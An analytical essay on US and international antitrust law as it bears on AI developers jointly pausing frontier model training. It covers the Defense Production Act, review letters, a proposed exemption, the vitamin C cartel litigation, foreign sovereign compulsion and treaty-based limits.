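David Sacks replied to Amodei's essay within a day. He had been the White House's AI czar until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, would discipline them better than an approval process.

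Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He presumably meant that each company could decline to build it. Read literally, though, he was telling two competitors to stop asking for permission and make the agreement that Section 1 is most likely to forbid. An adviser's post would not have protected them if they had followed it.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke two days later and stressed that he was giving a personal opinion. He did not name Anthropic. Godoy quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would act as barriers to entry and protect the leading companies from challengers. The Trump administration later made the same point more bluntly, according to Law360, when it called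 the request "moat-digging". (In business slang a moat is anything that keeps competitors out.)

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but the combination he objected to doesn't show which motive the companies had. A cartel would want rules that keep newcomers out while its members compete less. A sincere safety campaigner would also want both a joint slowdown and rules that bind outsiders, because a pause among four companies fails if a fifth can ignore it. Congress would therefore have to judge the request by its terms.

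Ferguson had added that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. Trump gave his own answer at the end of September in a White House accord on audits and internal controls, which six AI companies signed after meeting with him. The accord does not require or protect a pause. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes it to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

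### A law that orders developers to stop

Congress could forbid anyone to start a training run above a set size before 2028. Each developer would hold off because the law required it, so a customer would have no agreement to challenge. This would give developers the strongest protection against antitrust suits, and it would also bind companies that never wanted to pause.

The protection covers only what the order requires. If the law required a six-month halt and the leading developers agreed among themselves to extend it to nine months, the last three months would be an ordinary agreement between competitors. A law that only encouraged coordination would leave more doubt about whether developers were protected. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court blocked an antitrust suit against investment banks because it conflicted with securities regulators' supervision of the same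 conduct. But courts are reluctant to infer that Congress meant to displace antitrust law, so a careful drafter would state the exemption expressly.

The government has already restricted a developer's models without any agreement between competitors. In 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for 18 days because of concerns about their capabilities, according to Just Security. The controls limited where the models could go but did not address whether Anthropic could train the next one. A general order to stop training would probably need a new statute, and the administration is unlikely to ask for one because it has just chosen self-regulation.

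### A Defense Production Act agreement

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate the production and distribution of masks and other equipment during the pandemic.

Officials must attend the meetings where companies work out the agreement, and must keep a transcript. The Attorney General must then find in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. An approved agreement can last up to five years. Companies that prove they followed its terms have a defence to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, including cases brought by private plaintiffs.

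The main doubt is whether the Defense Production Act covers a pause. The companies that used it in 2020 were trying to get more supplies to hospitals, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to produce less. A plaintiff would argue that a statute meant to support production can't be used to stop it. The developers could answer that the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that a model capable of taking down the internet threatens that infrastructure. Judges usually defer to the president on defence, so the developers might well win.

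Section 708 is probably the best route that needs no new law. It makes officials responsible for the agreement from the start and gives the public a record of how the companies reached it. But it works only if the president and the Attorney General want a pause, and the administration's remarks in the autumn suggest that they don't.

### Review letters and agency guidance

A company that is unsure whether a plan complies with antitrust law can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The letter states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The department can still sue later, although it rarely sues companies that described their plans fully and honestly. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither document prevents a state or a customer from suing, though a judge might find its reasoning persuasive.

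Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow when researchers have just found a dangerous flaw. Officials can move faster, though. In 2020 both agencies promised to answer questions about pandemic projects within seven days. For a pause, the content of the letter would be a bigger obstacle than the delay. The department could easily approve a plan to share test results, but it would find it much harder to write that four leading companies may agree to stop developing their products, since it prosecutes other companies for limiting output.

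The agencies could also publish general guidance. In the public inquiry of early 2026, RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other organisations asked for guidance on AI safety. In-house lawyers could learn from it which kinds of cooperation officials regard as safe, and courts sometimes consult such guidance. But the agencies can withdraw it, as they did with their earlier guidelines in December 2024, and it can't take away anyone else's right to sue.

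Supporters of an exemption cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In April 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing information about computer attacks. Companies remained uneasy, and 20 months later Congress passed a statute exempting that sharing. The new AI bill copies much of the statute's wording.

The 2015 statute is a much better precedent for the bill's first exemption than for its second. A bank that warns another bank about a virus still competes with it for customers, and Just Security concedes that the statute may have changed little about what was legal; it mostly removed doubt. The second exemption, for agreed delays, would legalise something that courts might otherwise hold illegal without examining its effects, so Congress would be making a far bigger decision than it did in 2015.

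### The Clean Truck Partnership

A deal can be legally risky even if a government is part of it, as the Clean Truck Partnership shows. In July 2023 the California Air Resources Board, which sets the state's pollution rules, made an agreement with the main American truck and engine makers and their trade association. California promised to align some of its rules with federal ones and to give the industry at least four years' notice of new requirements. In return, the manufacturers promised to meet California's standards, including its targets for selling zero-emission trucks, even if someone successfully challenged the state's power to set them.

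That last promise caused the antitrust trouble. Manufacturers had to obey California's rule anyway as long as it was valid, but if a court struck it down, they would still be limiting their sales of diesel trucks because of a deal their competitors had also signed.

The FTC closed its investigation in August 2025, after Daimler, International, Paccar, Volvo and the trade association disowned the agreement as unenforceable and promised not to make another like it. No court ruled on whether the partnership had been illegal. By then the federal government also opposed California's policy, so the outcome may reflect a change of president as much as antitrust law.

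If a future administration privately encouraged the leading AI developers to pause and they did, the next administration could still pursue the agreement, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. Private plaintiffs would have four years to sue for damages. The Supreme Court held in *Socony* (1940) that tacit approval by officials did not immunise the oil companies' scheme, and carmakers later faced a federal lawsuit over their joint work on smog although the government had encouraged it.

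A state can protect companies from federal antitrust liability if it does more than sign a deal. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not forbid restraints that a state itself imposes. Private companies share this immunity if the state has clearly adopted the restraint as its policy and actively supervises how they carry it out. California could in principle order a pause and appoint inspectors, but companies would not be protected merely because the governor joined them in announcing one.

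### The routes compared

| Route | What it would protect | Federal enforcers | States | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law ordering developers to stop | A pause, as far as the law requires it | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Exemption in the July bill | Talks and a pause, if the companies prove their purpose | Bound, but can seek an order against a pause that raises the risk | Bound, where state law is consistent with federal law | Bound |
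| Defense Production Act agreement | Talks and probably a pause, with official approval | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Justice Department review letter | The plan described, most likely talks | The department can change its mind | Not bound | Not bound |
| Agency guidance | Mostly talks and joint testing | Can withdraw it | Not bound | Not bound |
| Informal encouragement | Nothing | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |

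A friendly official could offer the routes in the last three rows quickly, but they leave private plaintiffs, who are the most likely to sue, free to do so, as the four subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* have shown. A developer that wants protection from private suits needs a statute or an agreement made under one.

### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption say competition leaves companies too little time to check their models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued in a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026) that an exemption would also take away companies' "excuse for staying silent" about threats. Members of the Law Reform Institute made the fullest case for an exemption in Just Security, but the institute advised the bill's sponsors, so this is not a neutral assessment.

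Under a recent executive order, the government may review a new frontier model for 30 days before release if the developer volunteers. Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all think 90 days would be safer. None of them wants to be the only one to wait two extra months, so without an agreement the government gets 30 days. But a court might treat an agreement to wait 90 days as an output restriction, because it would delay their products. Customers would probably benefit little from getting a model two months earlier if the government would have found a serious flaw in that time.

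The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection, and published their answers in November in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026). It reported that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, though it did not name the experts or give a tally. Two suggested review letters. One of the two wanted prompt replies and also warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expert thought developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate AI directly.

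At least one expert was open to an exemption because explicit coordination without one risked a slippery slope. Another objected to the idea that safety could simply be weighed against lost competition under existing law, and thought that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) arguably rules out such weighing and that agencies aren't equipped to do it anyway.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks the waiver debate makes the law look stricter than it is. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that several existing routes give companies room for joint safety work.

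Some people who say "no exemption is needed" mean that the cooperation AI safety requires is already legal. This is probably true of shared tests and accident reports, and guidance would be enough to reassure the lawyers. Others mean that an agreement to slow down is illegal and should stay that way. Neither group offers developers a lawful way to make a binding pause. If such a pause is necessary, guidance on current law won't make it legal, and the supporters of an exemption are right that Congress has to act.

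Hanley and Rao regard the industry's request as a ruse and think Congress should not trust the companies with that power. They meant their structure for safety talks to serve only "until real leadership arrives in Washington", which would leave the larger decisions to a government.

An exemption seems likely to entrench the leading companies under some designs but not others. A pause that covers only the four leaders would give smaller developers a chance to catch up, so it would weaken the leaders if it lasted. The leaders would gain more from a pause combined with licensing rules that newcomers can't afford to meet, the combination Ferguson warned about. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting each exempted pause to a few months, requiring an outside body to confirm the risk, and publishing the notices. The July bill does none of these things, and adding them would address some of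 its critics' objections without making a genuine safety pause much harder to arrange.

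## The vitamin C case and internationally agreed limits on training

Congress could protect American developers that pause together, but it could not make a Chinese or French company stop. If those companies stay out, a pause is useful only until one of them catches up. If they join, the pause comes under several countries' competition laws. European enforcers would probably call it a restriction by object. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors to agree to limit output or to restrict the development of new technology or products. The second prohibition fits a halt to training more closely than anything in the Sherman Act.

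American law is probably still the biggest risk, because of treble damages and class actions. But a foreign developer may be able to argue that a foreign government ordered it to stop training, a defence that OpenAI lacks. American courts considered that defence over 16 years in a case about vitamin C.

### When US law reaches conduct abroad

In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of agreeing to limit cover for pollution in North America. According to the plaintiffs, most Californian businesses could then hardly buy such cover. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act covers what companies do abroad if they intended and caused a substantial effect on the American market.

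The reinsurers argued that British law allowed what they had done, and the British government supported them. Five justices thought this made no difference, because two countries' laws conflict only if a company can't obey both, and British law had not required the reinsurers to agree on anything. A Chinese developer that joined a pause that Beijing permitted but did not require would be in the same position.

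The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 excludes foreign trade other than imports from the Sherman Act, unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic or import trade. If the Chinese developer DeepSeek sells access to its model to a customer in Ohio, that sale is probably an import, so a US court could hear the customer's claim. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models for free. An American company that builds on those models would lose something if new versions stopped coming, but it would have difficulty putting a dollar figure on the loss.

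Customers outside the United States have less protection under American antitrust law. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), a case about an earlier, mostly European vitamin cartel, the Supreme Court held that foreign buyers could not sue under the Sherman Act for losses independent of the cartel's effects in America. A Claude subscriber in Brazil would therefore probably have to sue in another country, even though Anthropic is American.

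### The vitamin C cartel

By 2001 Chinese companies had about 60 per cent of the world market for vitamin C, according to the Second Circuit's *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (2021). American buyers sued four manufacturers in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting supply. The companies hardly disputed this, but said Chinese law had required it.

After a price war in the 1990s, Chinese officials set production quotas, licensed exporters and told them to agree on prices in a committee of a state-supervised chamber of commerce. China loosened these rules after joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. From 2002 the chamber instead checked export contracts and stamped a seal, called a chop, only on those that met the agreed minimum price. That minimum was $3.35 a kilogram for much of the period.

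In June 2003 the manufacturers agreed on a floor of $9.20, much more than the minimum, but within weeks all of them were quoting less. They also agreed to limit production in the first half of 2004 to "stabilize the market", an output restriction like the one a pause would create.

China's Ministry of Commerce filed a brief supporting the companies in 2006, the Chinese government's first official appearance in a US court. The ministry argued that the buyers had mistaken government regulation for a cartel. The buyers replied that China had told the WTO in 2002 that it "gave up export administration" of vitamin C.

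The trial court sided with the buyers. Three defendants settled for a total of $33.5 million. In March 2013 a jury found the remaining two, Hebei Welcome and its parent company, liable for $54.1 million. After trebling that sum and adjusting for the settlements and lawyers' fees, the judge ordered them to pay about $147.8 million.

### How far to trust a foreign government's account

The appeals court threw out the award in *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (2016). It held that when a foreign government appears in court and explains its own law, American judges must accept any reasonable explanation.

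The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018). It held that a judge must give respectful consideration to a foreign government's account of its own law, but may still decide that the account is wrong. The Court told judges to consider how clear, thorough and well supported the account is, why the government gave it, how transparent the country's legal system is, what authority the official has, and whether the government has said the same thing before.

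The case then went back to the appeals court, which in August 2021 again ruled for the companies, by two votes to one. The majority gave considerable weight to the ministry's authority over foreign trade, but were more sceptical of its motives, because it was trying to spare Chinese companies a large bill. They also found it entirely plausible that China had exaggerated to the WTO how much it had deregulated. Even so, they concluded from the regulations and the industry's own records that Chinese law had required the manufacturers to coordinate prices.

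The judges therefore faced a true conflict between the two countries' laws, and they turned to comity, meaning restraint out of respect for another state's law. The companies and their conduct were Chinese, and a large award might damage relations with China. The judges also thought the US government would expect a Chinese court to excuse an American exporter that had fixed prices on US government orders. The foreseeable harm to American buyers weighed against dismissal. The majority decided that the case should never have gone to trial and ordered its dismissal. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case a second time in October 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2022). Three of the companies had already settled for $33.5 million before the other two won.

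The dissenting judge thought the companies could easily have obeyed both countries. They could have resigned from the committee, as its charter allowed, and independently set prices above the minimum. An executive of one manufacturer had testified that nobody outside the company told it to charge more than $3.35. *Divined Comity*, a law review note, also argues that the courts were wrong to dismiss the case on comity grounds. The dissent seems stronger on the facts, because the government had enforced only the minimum price. A plaintiff suing Chinese AI developers would make the same argument about any part of a pause that went beyond Beijing's order.

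The 2021 decision also binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and would hear any appeal in *Buist v. Anthropic*, could weigh the same facts differently.

### Compulsion, comity and act of state

Lawyers use three doctrines when a foreign government is involved, and they are easy to confuse.

Foreign sovereign compulsion is a defence for a company that a foreign government ordered to break American law. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion*, the company generally has to show that it risked severe penalties for disobeying and that it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The penalty must also be likely, and a bank could not rely on its country's secrecy laws because it had previously ignored them without being prosecuted. In 1970 a Delaware court accepted the defence from oil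 companies in Venezuela, where the government closely supervised their sales and could suspend their right to ship oil.

Comity depends less on the severity of penalties, but its result is less certain. In the vitamin C case, the judges considered only what Chinese law required on its face, not how harshly officials would have punished a company that refused. That mattered because the penalties by then were fairly mild, such as a warning or loss of membership in the chamber. Even when the laws conflict, though, the judge still has to weigh that conflict against American interests. In *Vitamin C and Comity*, Dodge questioned whether the court had chosen the right form of comity when it first dismissed the case.

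Under the act of state doctrine, American courts will not declare invalid an official act that a foreign government carried out in its own territory. The Ninth Circuit relied on the doctrine in 1981 to dismiss a union's price-fixing suit against OPEC, whose member governments had limited oil production. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *W.S. Kirkpatrick v. Environmental Tectonics* (1990), holding that it does not apply merely because a case might embarrass a foreign government. The doctrine would rarely help AI companies, because a judge would not have to declare any Chinese regulation invalid to find that two developers agreed to stop training.

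Under all three doctrines, a government's encouragement or permission protects a company less than an order does. A company that is merely encouraged to join a cartel can refuse without disobeying either country. If approval were enough to protect a company, any government could let its exporters overcharge Americans. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), Canada had appointed one of the defendants its exclusive wartime buyer of vanadium, a metal used in steel. The Supreme Court held that this did not protect the defendants, because nothing in Canadian law had compelled them to shut out a competitor.

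Companies also can't safely rely on a government order they arranged themselves. In *United States v. Sisal Sales* (1927), American banks had persuaded Mexican officials to give them tax advantages that helped them monopolise sisal, a fibre used for rope. The Supreme Court held them liable because they had brought about the result by their own deliberate acts. AI developers may lobby governments for a pause, but their legal position would be weaker if they had already agreed to stop and then asked Beijing for an order to protect the agreement from antitrust liability.

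### Steel limits negotiated by the State Department

American officials have previously asked foreign competitors to limit their sales. In 1968 the State Department negotiated with Japanese and European steelmakers, who promised in letters to keep their exports to the United States below set tonnages from 1969 and described these promises as voluntary. The steelmakers renewed the promises in 1972, and Consumers Union, which publishes product tests, sued the steelmakers and the officials involved.

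The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, declared that the executive branch had no power to exempt the arrangements from antitrust law. The appeals court did not rule on that point because Consumers Union had by then dropped its antitrust claim. In *Consumers Union of U. S., Inc. v. Kissinger*, McGowan (1974) considered only whether the executive had regulated foreign trade without Congress's permission, and held that it had not. Judge Danaher, who agreed with him, quoted the dissenting judge's view that the court had to decide the case "as if the complaint had never contained a claim under the antitrust laws".

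*Kissinger* shows only that State Department officials may make the request, so an AI developer can't cite the decision to show that such a request protects the developer.

Congress then gave the steelmakers the antitrust protection that the State Department could not. The Trade Act of 1974 shielded them from liability for steel limits they had accepted at the Secretary of State's request, provided that the limits ended by 1 January 1975. The protection covered only steel and a period that was already over. The Act suggests that the companies and their lawyers took the antitrust risk seriously, even though the US government had asked for the limits.

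### A treaty or parallel national orders

If the United States and China signed a treaty banning training runs above a set size until 2029, Congress might implement it by statute and Beijing by regulation. OpenAI and DeepSeek would then stop such runs because the law required it, without having agreed to anything with each other. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), when it held that landlords do not conspire merely by obeying the same rent ceiling.

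The treaty alone might not protect developers. Under *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a treaty that the United States has ratified is not always enforceable in U.S. courts until Congress passes a law to implement it. Developers that stopped training after the treaty was signed but before that law took effect would still have to show that each had decided independently.

Developers would also need to be careful if the treaty left them something to settle among themselves. For example, it might cap the total computing power that each country uses for training and let the country's developers divide it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would then have to meet and agree on shares, much as the vitamin C manufacturers coordinated their export quotas. Congress could avoid this problem by having a regulator assign the shares or by expressly exempting the meetings from antitrust law.

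The two governments could also issue matching orders without a treaty. These orders would protect developers as well as a treaty would while they lasted, but either government could withdraw its order at any time. As with a domestic law, neither order would protect an agreement that went further than the order required.

A government's order to its own companies does not protect another country's companies. If Beijing ordered its developers to stop training and American developers agreed with them to do the same, only the Chinese companies could plead compulsion, because the American companies would have been free to refuse.

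The Chinese government could make its developers' defence much easier by publishing the order, stating the limit and the penalty clearly, and describing the order the same way everywhere. If a Chinese diplomat told the United Nations that the companies were acting voluntarily, a plaintiff would quote the speech, as the vitamin C buyers quoted China's statement to the WTO.

### A political declaration or a private pact

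Governments can sign a declaration much more easily than a treaty. Suppose the leaders of twenty countries announce that frontier developers should slow down, and the developers do. The declaration doesn't legally require anyone to stop, so a company can't claim compulsion or a true conflict of laws. If each developer decides alone to follow the leaders' advice, that is lawful conscious parallelism. But if they meet to settle what "slow down" means, they probably have an agreement, and the leaders' approval won't excuse it. Companies remain legally free to refuse even a commitment they regard as morally binding, as some described the White House accord of September 2026.

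Developers that jointly followed such a declaration would be in roughly the same position as the steelmakers before Congress acted, or a slightly worse one. The State Department had at least negotiated specific tonnages with the steelmakers, so everyone knew what the government wanted.

A private pact between American and Chinese developers would carry the most legal risk. American antitrust law applies under *Hartford Fire* if the pact is meant to affect American customers and does, and a pact among the leading developers could hardly avoid affecting them. The Chinese government's approval would not help the Chinese members unless it amounted to an order.

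American members of a pause agreement could also end up paying the Chinese members' share of damages. Suppose three American and two Chinese developers agree to pause, and a jury finds that customers lost $100 million, which is trebled to $300 million. If a judge dismisses the Chinese companies on comity grounds, or if they lose and Chinese courts refuse to enforce the judgment, the plaintiffs can try to collect the whole sum from the Americans. An American company's general counsel would therefore have good reason to refuse to sign, even if the Chinese companies' lawyers were comfortable with the agreement.

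### No binding limit yet

No government or international body appears to have published an official text in 2026 that would create a binding international limit on training. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, but they may train larger models if they do.

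World leaders at the United Nations spoke in September about reining in the race to build superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urged lawyers to start work on international regulation.

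A treaty would need a way to check compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can verify. If they are right, governments could use public inspectors, and competitors would not have to show each other their training plans.

Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that limits accepted by a few companies, or even by one country, will fail without a global agreement. He is probably right about the race, since a developer outside the limits could carry on. But he wants the leading companies to reach "a strong, shared agreement on limits" first. Under US antitrust law that is the riskiest place to start, because the companies would be agreeing before any government required them to. They would be much safer asking governments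 for the limits and waiting for a law before agreeing on any of their own.
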